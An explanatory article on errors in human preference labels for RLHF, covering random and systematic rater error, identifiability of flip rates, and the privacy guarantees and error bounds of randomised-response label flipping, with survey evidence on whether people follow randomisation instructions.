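# Known and unknown corruption in human feedback for AI: what each allows us to guarantee

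## Human feedback and the errors in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and about an hour of such comparisons could teach a simulated robot a backflip. RLHF later became famous through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training language models.

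People's judgements contain errors, and engineers sometimes add more to protect the judges' privacy. The guarantees a developer can make about the trained system depend at least as much on what the developer knows about these errors as on how many there are.

### From two responses to a training signal

For a language model, the procedure starts with a prompt and two responses sampled from the model. A rater reads both and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. Raters compare responses instead of scoring them because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give comparisons more easily in some domains.

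The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of labels. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the AI so that its responses score higher. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and fit the AI to the labels directly. Either way, the raters influence the AI only through their labels. If they consistently overrate some feature of a response, any reward model trained on those labels will score it too highly, and the AI will learn to produce more of it.

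AI systems now supply much of this feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. AI companies still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, though. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes the stronger claim that oversight of AI still ultimately depends on human judgement, and warns that training builds into AI systems the errors people make under time pressure.

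### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model takes a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A's reward is 2.2 points higher, the chance is 90%. Halving that lead to 1.1 points lowers the chance to 75%, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this comparison to describe a noisier rater. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the chances. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

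Training uses the rule in reverse, to infer rewards from raters' choices. For each label, the developer computes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and adjusts the model to minimize the average. If raters choose A over B three times in four, the best fit scores A about 1.1 points higher than B, so anything that distorts the share of choices also distorts the reward.

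The model already specifies how noise enters the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes each rater as having a hidden utility for every response. A random disturbance is added to each utility, and the rater picks the response with the larger total. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have given. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more data may be needed to average out the noise.

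Noise of this kind is fairly harmless because it becomes rarer as the gap in quality between two responses grows. Real raters also make mistakes on easy pairs, and such mistakes are almost impossible under the plain Bradley–Terry model.

### The recorded judgement and the intended one

Corruption is any process that makes the recorded judgement differ from the one we wanted to record. In its most general form it is a table of probabilities,

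P(recorded label | intended label, item, rater),

where the item is the prompt with its two responses. Almost all the theory simplifies this table. The simplest version has a single flip rate η, the same for every item and every rater. If the intended labels favour A with probability p, the recorded ones favour it with probability

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p,

the form that *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses for preference data. A looser version gives each intended label its own error rate. Looser again is item-dependent noise, in which, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes it, harder or more ambiguous examples attract more wrong labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) carries this over to preferences, with two flip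 rates that both vary with the item. Rates can vary between raters as well, since a nurse and a student will not misjudge the same medical answers.

All of these definitions depend on the word "intended", which can mean at least three things. It may be a fact, such as which of two programs runs correctly. It may be a considered preference. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that people say they want accurate answers but in the moment reward the answer that feels right given what they already believe. Or it may be what this rater would say if rested and informed. That reading fits *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper that traces unreliable labels to gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. An error rate is meaningful only once someone has chosen what the labels are supposed to measure. A rater who picks a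 flattering falsehood has made an error on all three readings, but the label is accurate if we only wanted to know what pleased the rater.

Some ratings may have no correct value to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They call such answers non-attitudes, which are responses from people who have no opinion but have to enter something.

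### Random and systematic error

Suppose raters are wrong 10% of the time on questions with a definite answer. If each rater has a 10% chance of error on every question, independently of the others, a majority vote of eleven raters is wrong about three times in ten thousand. If instead all raters share a false belief that misleads them on one question in ten, and they answer the rest correctly, the average error rate is still 10%, but the majority is wrong on every affected question, no matter how many raters vote.

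Only the shared false belief is a systematic error, meaning one that biases answers in the same direction on similar items. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a procedure can overcome random noise by sampling enough answers, but has to ask different questions to overcome systematic error.

Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to systematic error, because raters who share a false belief will agree with each other. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites disagreement rates of around 25% among human labellers. Two raters who each make independent mistakes on 15% of clear-cut questions would disagree about that often.

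Researchers disagree about how much of the error in human labels is systematic. Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated data is the reverse, so human labels become very reliable after careful filtering. But the book also lists biases that pass easily from raters to models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user. "Low-bias" is therefore best read as a comparison with AI judges. Inconsistency between ratings can also accompany a systematic difference in scores. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

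A reward model gains little from memorising random slips, because they follow no pattern. But a shared bias follows a pattern, often a simple one, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) observes that fitting it can greatly reduce training loss. The problem grows as tasks get harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research questions people cannot easily check, human approval does not indicate correctness, and systematic errors may go unnoticed.

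### Four degrees of knowledge

An analyst may know the corruption probabilities without estimating them, because somebody fixed them by design. In randomised response, a machine reverses each label with a probability chosen in advance, so that no single label reveals for certain what its rater chose. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, set that probability, η, through a privacy parameter ε, with η = 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1.1, the machine flips about a quarter of the labels.

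For labels from ordinary raters, analysts often assume the error probabilities rather than measure them. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater has a 10% chance of answering uniformly at random, which gives a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are correct. They reasoned, surely correctly, that people make some errors even when one clip is much better than the other, but they did not measure the 10%. A wrong figure can increase error. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one method that assumes a positive flip rate had an error of 0.311 on data with no flips, compared with 0.162 for a fit that used the correct labels.

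A more cautious analyst assumes only a limit on the amount of corruption. Weng and colleagues use Peter Huber's classic model from robust statistics, in which each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary, unknown source. The post on dodging systematic errors instead limits the fraction of questions the human gets wrong, with no information about which ones. This allows the human to be wrong every time on some questions, whereas in Huber's model the labels for every question are mostly uncorrupted.

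Human feedback often comes with no model of its errors. Raters get tired, skim, misremember or trust an answer because it sounds confident, and their error rates vary from item to item in ways that nobody has recorded. This is true of ordinary preference data until somebody measures the errors.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Suppose that 65% of a very large number of labels prefer response A to response B. The formula for q allows many explanations, three of which are these:

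| Intended preference for A | Flip rate η | Recorded preference for A | Implied lead of A in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 1/8 | 65% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 65% | 1.39 |

Collecting more labels for this pair would only confirm the 65%, not show which row is correct, yet the implied lead in reward more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. The ambiguity is worse if the flip rate may exceed one half, because an intended preference of 20% with three quarters of the labels flipped also gives 65%. For this reason, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* treats the flip rate as identifiable only below one half.

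An analyst who knows the flip rate η can resolve the ambiguity by solving the formula for p, which gives p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η). With η = 1/4, p is (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 = 80%. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any sampling error in the 65%, so the analyst needs four times as many labels for the same precision.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, comparisons across many different pairs can reveal the flip rate η, which a single pair cannot. As the gap in quality between two responses grows, the share of labels favoring the better one would level off at 1 − η instead of approaching 100%, and the height of that plateau would give η. But this inference depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) warns that slight departures from the assumed form can produce very different estimates of the error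 rates.

Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, dropped the assumed shape and tried to learn only the most probable true label for each item, not its probability. They let each true label have its own unknown error rate, the same for all items. They proved that, even when the analyst knows how common each true label is, the noisy data determine the most probable label only if there are exactly two labels and both are equally common. Preference data can meet this condition, since shuffling the order of the responses makes "first" and "second" win equally often. The data then determine which response in each pair is more likely to be preferred, but training a reward model also requires the strength of that preference.

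The other option is to use outside information. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that a few clean labels, together with assumptions about how similar items behave, can make even each item's error rate identifiable.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee here is a proved limit on how far the learned reward, or the AI trained on it, can be from the right one. In the best case, the error shrinks to zero as data accumulates. Randomised response allows this. If η is known to be one quarter, the estimate for the pair above approaches 80%. Weng and colleagues prove a matching result for whole language models, under standard assumptions about the data and the class of models. The shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, and the privacy noise only multiplies it by a constant.

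If the analyst knows only a limit on corruption, more labels reduce the error only to a certain level. If at most 10% of the labels come from an unknown source, that source might always favour A or never favour it. A recorded 65% preference for A is then compatible with any true preference from about 61% to 72%, however many labels are collected. In the general result of Weng and colleagues, this remaining error is an extra term proportional to α that does not depend on n. Known lower bounds for simpler problems imply that no algorithm can remove it.

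With no limit on the corruption, the recorded 65% is compatible with any true preference, and the error is unbounded. A nearly correct model of the rater does not guarantee a small error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied rewards inferred from people's actions instead of their comparisons. They constructed human biases that stay arbitrarily close to the assumed behaviour in every situation and still throw the inferred reward off by more than half of the largest possible squared error. The construction is adversarial because it places the bias on exactly the actions that the learner observes, and they doubt that it would arise in practice. They also show that if the probability of each action responds smoothly enough to changes in the reward (technically, strong log-concavity), the expected squared error is at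 most a constant times the error in the human model. This bound shrinks only as the human model improves, and the smoothness condition can fail even in a simple navigation task.

Simulations suggest that the choice of error model deserves at least as much attention as the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the standard noisy-but-rational human did far more damage than the type of irrationality did when the learner knew which type it faced. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits and buys the flashy one. A robot that is unaware of this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case the paper considers, the person's feedback is the worst, under the true reward, of all the options the robot thinks the person had, so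 the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

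## Preference labels flipped at random by a machine

In 1965 S. L. Warner proposed a way to survey people about things they might lie about. Each respondent secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a six say whether the statement "I have used marijuana" is true of them, and everyone else says whether "I have never used marijuana" is true. The interviewer hears a yes or a no without knowing which statement it answers. Users say yes one time in six and non-users five times in six, so if the share of users is p, the share of yeses is p/6 + 5(1 − p)/6. If 75 people in 100 say yes, the interviewer estimates that p is 12.5%, while learning very little about any one respondent.

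A developer can treat preference labels the same way. Before a label leaves the rater's device, software reverses it with a fixed probability η, and the developer trains on the labels it receives. Software keeps to the stated probability, which people using dice may not. Raters may need this protection because their preferences can be revealing. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of politically charged prompts, where the choice between two answers may expose a rater's beliefs or group membership. The prompts and responses are often public or written by a model, so most of this research protects only the label. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomised response as a standard way to do that, but studies the harder case in which the prompt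 and responses are sensitive too. Flipping the label would not hide an illness that a patient describes in a prompt.

### How much a flipped label reveals

A randomiser R satisfies local label privacy with parameter ε if, for any two true labels y and y′ and any reported label z,

P(R(y) = z) ≤ e^ε · P(R(y′) = z).

"Local" means the randomiser acts before the developer sees anything. Under the inequality, any report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other.

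The machine reports A with probability 1 − η if the rater prefers A, and with probability η if the rater prefers B. For η below one half, the condition is therefore (1 − η)/η ≤ e^ε. The smallest η that satisfies it makes the two sides equal, which gives η = 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the machine reverses about 27% of the labels.

Jiang and colleagues show that seeing the reported label can multiply or divide someone's odds on a rater's true preference by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, someone who started out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure, and someone who started at 90% can reach at most 96%. The limit also holds for anything computed from the reported label, including a trained model, as long as the original label doesn't enter the computation by another route.

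Developers can easily overlook that the original labels leak into a model when they fine-tune it on the preferred responses, as they often do before preference training. Jiang and colleagues avoid the leak by fine-tuning on both responses equally, which teaches the model the format of the data without revealing which response was preferred.

### Correcting a proportion

Because the developer knows the machine's flip rate, the reported share q = η + (1 − 2η)p again yields p, the share of raters who prefer A:

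p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

Warner's survey fits the same formula with η = 5/6. A known flip rate above one half causes no difficulty because the analyst can reverse all the answers, and only η = 1/2 destroys all the information.

Dividing by 1 − 2η multiplies the sampling error in q by 1/(1 − 2η). Substituting the formula for η turns this factor into

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which comes back in nearly every result below. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, keeping the original precision takes c(ε)² times as many.

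| ε | Flip rate η | Highest certainty for a guesser who starts at 50% | Error multiplied by c(ε) | Labels multiplied by c(ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 20.0 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 2.16 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The last two columns are exact when raters split evenly. For lopsided pairs, the required multiple of labels is higher, because clean labels would have varied little and the machine's flips add variation. If 90% of raters prefer A, ε = 1 requires about 11 times as many labels, not 4.7.

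### The debiased loss

A training set usually contains only one label for each pair of responses, so there is no share to correct. The correction has to go into the loss, one label at a time. Write ℓ(y) for the ordinary loss on a label and ℓ(−y) for the loss on the same label reversed. The aim is a new loss, ℓ̃, whose average over the machine's coin equals the loss on the label the rater gave:

(1 − η)ℓ̃(y) + ηℓ̃(−y) = ℓ(y)

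(1 − η)ℓ̃(−y) + ηℓ̃(y) = ℓ(−y)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̃(−y) cancel, and the left side becomes [(1 − η)² − η²]ℓ̃(y), which is (1 − 2η)ℓ̃(y). So

ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − η)ℓ(y) − ηℓ(−y)]/(1 − 2η).

To check this, suppose the rater chose y. The developer computes ℓ̃(y) with probability 1 − η and ℓ̃(−y) with probability η. In the average, the two ℓ(−y) terms have weights −η(1 − η)/(1 − 2η) and +η(1 − η)/(1 − 2η), so they cancel. The weight on ℓ(y) is [(1 − η)² − η²]/(1 − 2η) = 1, so the average equals the clean loss ℓ(y).

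At ε = 1 the debiased loss is 1.58 times the loss on the reported label minus 0.58 times the loss on its reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if h is the reward model's margin in favour of the reported winner, the ordinary loss is −log σ(h) and the debiased loss simplifies to −log σ(h) − 0.58h. The debiased loss has no lower limit, so a very flexible model could memorise individual labels and push the loss down indefinitely by inflating their margins. In practice, the margins have to be bounded.

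A developer who trains on flipped labels without the correction learns the right direction for each preference but underestimates its strength. If 80% of raters prefer A, only 64% of the reported labels favor A at ε = 1, and the implied lead in reward is 0.57 instead of 1.39. Even a unanimous preference is reported as 73%, which implies a lead of exactly 1. In general, the lead estimated without the correction never exceeds ε.

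An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows this effect. Their method, PrivDPO, leaves the labels alone and randomises the size and direction of each training update. Ordinary DPO makes an update proportional to ψ, the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite of the rater's choice. PrivDPO replaces ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) most of the time, and with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability η. These are the same updates that the debiased loss would make on randomly flipped labels. Their comparison method, which they call randomised response, flips the labels and applies no correction. The experiment therefore measures the value of the correction, although they present the result as an advantage of perturbing updates over perturbing labels.

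The experiments used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. At ε = 1, the corrected method ranked 63.6% of test pairs the way the raters did, compared with 60.3% without the correction and 64.8% for training on clean labels. The average margin between preferred and rejected responses was 0.316 with the correction, 0.109 without it and 0.393 on clean labels. Without the correction, noisy labels thus reduced the margin far more than the accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic. At ε = 0.5, the corrected method's accuracy fell to 59.4%. Most of these figures come from a single random seed, though results reportedly varied little in preliminary runs with other seeds.

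Flipping the labels is more practical for repeated training passes, because the machine can flip each label once, store it, and reuse it any number of times with no further privacy loss. PrivDPO draws fresh noise each time it visits an example, so a second pass through the data doubles the privacy loss.

### Lower and upper bounds for reward estimation

The debiased loss is correct on average, but another method might still do better. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) addressed this question for a simple reward model in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the developer must estimate the weights from n labels. The features could be the output of a language model without its last layer, and the weights would then be that layer. Before the machine flips any labels, they follow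 the Bradley–Terry model.

Their lower bound covers every method that satisfies local label privacy, whether or not it uses randomised response. The expected squared error is at least a constant times

d/n + d/[(e^ε − 1)² n].

Here the error is essentially the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gap over the collected pairs. Privacy adds the second term; the first would be present without it. The proof constructs many sets of weights that imply noticeably different rewards, then shows that private labels carry too little information to tell these sets apart unless n is large. For small ε, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed.

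For the upper bound, Chowdhury and colleagues trained with the debiased loss, leaving out the division by 1 − 2η, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. They credit a similar loss to earlier work on classification with noisy labels. With high probability the error, this time not squared, is at most about

(C/γ) · c(ε) · √(d/n),

where C is a constant. The two bounds agree in how they depend on d, n and ε. What separates them is 1/γ, which measures how flat the logistic curve becomes at the largest reward gap the model allows. If that gap is 2, 1/γ is about 9.5, and if it is 5, about 150. When one response is much better than the other, nearly every label agrees, and the labels say little about exactly how much better it is. The match is therefore tight only when rewards stay within a narrow range, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave a milder dependence as an open problem.

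### Maximum likelihood with the flip rate built in

There is a more obvious way to use a known flip rate. If the reward model gives the reported winner a probability σ(h) of being the rater's choice, it gives the report itself the probability

(1 − 2η)σ(h) + η.

Ordinary maximum likelihood then finds the rewards that make the reports most probable. The model predicts the flipped labels directly, so the loss needs no correction.

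Chowdhury and colleagues tried this first and could prove a good bound only for weak privacy, with ε above a threshold set by the size of the features and weights. Their proof needed a loss that curves upwards everywhere, so that any move away from the best weights raises the loss by a definite amount. The likelihood loss instead levels off when a report strongly contradicts the model's prediction, because a random flip could explain the report. At ε = 1 it never exceeds 1.31, however high a probability the model gives the opposite answer, and it curves upwards only while h stays above −ε/2. Chowdhury and colleagues also observed that flipping pulls the predicted odds towards even, and took this as a sign that the likelihood was a poor fit for the task. They designed their debiased loss to restore the original odds.

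Weng and colleagues proved, without assuming curvature, that the weakness lay in the analysis. They first treat the flipped labels as valid data about the reports themselves. By a standard theorem, maximum likelihood learns the probabilities of those reports with an average squared error of about log(N)/n when it chooses among N candidate models. They then compare any two candidates. The η in the formula above is the same for both, so their predictions about reports differ by 1 − 2η times the difference in their predictions about raters. Dividing by 1 − 2η therefore converts an error about reports into an error about raters, and multiplies the squared error by c(ε)². The shrinking odds that Chowdhury and colleagues saw are the correct odds for the reports.

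So the likelihood achieves the same dependence on privacy as the debiased loss, and the lower bounds show that no private method can improve on that dependence. However, the theorem describes the exact minimum of the loss, which can be harder to find when the loss has flat regions. This is a weak reason to avoid the likelihood for large neural networks, since their training losses are already irregular.

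Weng and colleagues also compared the two losses, along with a squared-error version, at ε = 0.5. They trained GPT-2 Large five times with each loss on 1,442 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 61.5% of the time for the likelihood, 62.0% for the debiased loss and 61.6% for squared error. These differences are well within the variation between runs, but the test could easily have missed a real difference, because 1,442 flipped labels at ε = 0.5 carry about as much information as 87 clean ones. The starting model had also learned from the safe responses directly, so the experiment compares losses but does not demonstrate a training process that is private from start to finish.

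### Data coverage

A developer cares less about errors in the estimated reward than about how the resulting AI behaves. Suppose the preference data come from a reference model, and compare the trained AI with some target AI, such as the best one available. Weng and colleagues bound the shortfall in average reward by a constant times

κ · c(ε) · √(log(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of candidate AIs and δ the chance that the bound fails. Privacy enters only through c(ε).

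The factor κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards and also depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the kind of response that the target AI would give. Coverage enters through √C, where C is the ratio of the target's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the target's responses. If the target always gives an answer that the reference model produces 1% of the time, C is 100 and the error bound is ten times as large as with full coverage. Privacy at ε = 1 increases the bound much less, and the two increases multiply. The data need to cover only the target's responses, not those of every AI the developer might have trained. Weng and colleagues achieve this with a training objective that heavily penalises responses the reference model rarely produces.

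The shortfall shrinks faster if the objective includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, as it usually does in practice. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measured performance this way and proved a bound proportional to c(ε)²/n, so four times as many labels cut the shortfall to a quarter instead of a half. This happens because the penalty gives the objective a rounded peak, near which a small error in reward lowers performance by an amount roughly proportional to the error's square. Their method fits rewards by the same likelihood and then lowers each estimate according to how poorly the data cover it, so that the AI doesn't favor responses that look good only because few labels mention them. They also proved a matching lower bound that contains a coverage term, which means no method that works from a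 fixed dataset can avoid that term.

Wu and colleagues describe the effect of flipping as a smaller sample, with (1 − 2η)²n labels in place of n. This is a useful way to read their experiment, in which they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 38,821 comparisons:

| Training | Equivalent clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 53.8% |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | about 97 | 53.0% |
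| Private, ε = 0.5 | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private, ε = 2 | about 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO on clean labels | 38,821 | 70.4% |

With the equivalent of 97 labels, training brought no improvement. The ten-point gap between the last two rows is harder to explain, since 22,500 labels should be enough to narrow it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cautious reward estimates may be partly responsible. They didn't run their own method on clean labels, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from privacy and how much from the different training algorithm. Jiang and colleagues used DPO throughout and lost only about a point of accuracy at ε = 1, where they had the equivalent of about 34,000 clean labels.

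### Online training

A developer can improve coverage by collecting labels during training. In each round of Weng and colleagues' online method, a user submits a prompt and sees one response from the current AI and one from the reference model. The user's device may flip the preference label at random before sending it to the developer, who updates the AI using a likelihood that accounts for the flip rate. An extra term in the loss makes the AI more likely to try responses it has not explored.

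The bound after T rounds looks like the one for fixed data, with T in place of n and the same factor c(ε). But the coverage term now depends on whether any single dataset could have covered all the candidate AIs, which is a property of the problem and not of the data the developer collected. This bound requires exploration. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that drawing both responses from the latest version of the AI can leave a shortfall that never disappears.

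For the objective with the penalty, Wu and colleagues prove the stronger result that the total shortfall over all rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. Flipping multiplies the total by c(ε)², or 4.7 at ε = 1. But their algorithm has to compute the uncertainty about each response by searching over all plausible reward models, which is impractical when those models are large. They did not test this algorithm, only their method for fixed data.

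### Many labels from one person

So far ε has described the protection of a single label, but a rater may give hundreds, and the privacy losses add up. If a person's 50 labels all reflect the same political leaning, someone who sees all 50 reports can average out the flips just as the developer does. At ε = 1 per label, the guarantee only limits the change in a guesser's odds to a factor of up to e^50, which is practically no protection.

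The direct remedy is to divide each person's allowance among their labels. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method for n people who give m labels each, so that the machine flips each label using an allowance of ε/m. The error is then proportional to c(ε/m)/√(nm). For large m, c(ε/m) is about 2m/ε, so the error grows with √m. With a total allowance of ε = 3 per person, the machine flips 4.7% of labels if each person gives one and 48.5% if each gives 50, and the error is more than four times as large with 50 labels as with one. A developer who must use this method should therefore recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions.

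Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error when all of a person's labels are protected together. It falls as m increases, so in principle more labels should help. Part of the gap arises because the lower bound allows the developer to see the raw labels and protect them later, an arrangement known as central privacy. Chowdhury and colleagues had already shown how much this reduces error in the simpler case of one label per person. When the developer adds noise once, during training, the extra error falls with 1/(εn), compared with about 1/(ε√n) for local flipping. With enough data, central privacy adds very little error, but raters have to trust the developer with their answers.

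Zhang and colleagues instead propose a method that uses central privacy. Each training step averages the updates computed from each person's labels, discards people whose averages are far from the rest, and adds noise to what remains. Averages over many labels vary less from person to person, so less noise is needed to hide any one person. The theory assumes that everyone's labels reflect the same preferences, and where that is false, the method may discard people whose tastes are unusual but real. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with 1,800 people giving 50 labels each, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way beat its starting version 63% of the time at ε = 8. At ε = 3 it won 39% of the time, and every private method tested won less than 50% of the time.

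Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs and values. Because survey questions can have more than two answers, they used the general form of randomised response, in which the machine reports the true answer out of K possible answers with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. For K = 4 and ε = 1, the machine reports the true answer 48% of the time. Randomised response gave the lowest error at most levels of privacy, ahead of adding noise during training. Its error approached that of non-private training at around ε = 10.

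That result is less impressive than it sounds. Qi and colleagues calculate that at ε = 9 the machine changes, on average, fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels. At that setting, the guarantee allows a guesser's odds to move by a factor of about 8,100. Each label also summarised many people's answers, and the training set contained 20 rewordings of every question. If the machine randomises the answer separately for each rewording, the bound for that answer rises from ε to 20ε. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that privacy loss multiplies in this way for a respondent with many records, and leave the problem to later work.

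### What the correction recovers

All of these methods correct only the machine's flips. Suppose that 80% of considered judgements would favour A, but tired raters reverse their own answers 10% of the time. Their labels then favour A 74% of the time. At ε = 1, the machine's flips reduce this to 61%, and the correction restores it to 74%. More data will bring the estimate closer to 74%, not to 80%. A developer who also knew the raters' flip rate could combine the two rates into a single rate of 31.5%, and the same formula would return 80%. But nobody sets the raters' flip rate, and the developer cannot learn it from the privacy mechanism.

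The theorems explicitly assume that the clean label is the one the rater gave and that it follows the Bradley–Terry model based on the true reward. If most raters prefer a confident falsehood to a correct answer, the corrected estimate converges on a reward that favors the falsehood, with a margin of error that shrinks as more labels are collected.

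## People asked to randomise their own answers

Warner's formula gives the right share only if respondents roll the die and follow the result. Survey researchers have relied on respondents doing so in studies of doping, tax evasion and poaching, and some have tested whether they do by asking about behaviour the researchers could observe. Their findings bear on AI feedback because raters could also randomise their own preference labels. The developer would then know the probabilities in the instructions, but not whether the raters followed them.

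### Three survey designs

In the forced-response design, a random device decides whether a respondent answers truthfully or gives a fixed answer. *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design* (van den Hout, Böckenholt and van der Heijden, 2010) describes a version with two dice. Respondents say yes if the dice add up to 2, 3 or 4, no if they add up to 11 or 12, and otherwise tell the truth, which happens three times in four. In the unrelated-question design, the device sends some respondents to a harmless question instead, such as whether their mother was born in an even-numbered month, and the researcher cannot tell which question a "yes" answers.

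In the crosswise model, respondents see a sensitive question and a harmless one together, and report only whether their two answers are the same or different. The harmless question might be whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February, which is true of about one mother in six. Her birthday provides the randomness, so respondents don't need dice. If the researcher counts "different" as a yes to the sensitive question, the flip rate is about one in six, and the correction formula for machine flips applies unchanged.

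### Answers checked against actual cheating

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 6,152. Each could win two dollars in one of two dice games. In the prediction game, players privately guessed the result of a die roll, rolled the die on screen and said whether they had guessed right. The researchers could not identify individual cheats, but only one guess in six should be right, so they could work out the number of cheats from the surplus of claimed wins. In the roll-a-six game, players won by reporting a six, and the software recorded the roll, so the researchers knew exactly who had lied. About 25% of players cheated in the prediction game and 5% in the roll-a-six game.

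The researchers then asked the players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or through one of the three designs. These are the results for the prediction game:

| Question format | Estimated cheating rate | Cheats who denied it (false negatives) | Honest players counted as cheats (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | under 5% | 90% | about 0 |
| Forced response | under 5% | about 90% | below 0 |
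| Unrelated question | under 5% | 85% | about 0 |
| Crosswise | about 15% | about 72% | 10.7% |

The estimated rate fell below zero because some honest players answered "no" when instructed to say "yes". This left fewer "yes" answers than the forced answers alone should have produced, so the correction subtracted too much.

In the roll-a-six game, about 71% of the cheats admitted cheating when asked directly, and none of the three designs improved on that. The crosswise model again produced false positives, at a rate of 11.9%, and overestimated cheating by about eight percentage points. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheats would have admitted it if asked directly, because they knew the software might have recorded their roll, but felt able to lie again when the random device hid their answer.

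### Why more admissions can mean worse data

Most evaluations of these designs have no record of what each respondent actually did, so they compare the design's estimate with one from direct questioning and treat the higher as more accurate. This assumes that people hide bad behaviour but never falsely admit to it. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2021) found that 39 of 45 crosswise studies relied on this assumption, and that only eight assessed the effect of non-compliance.

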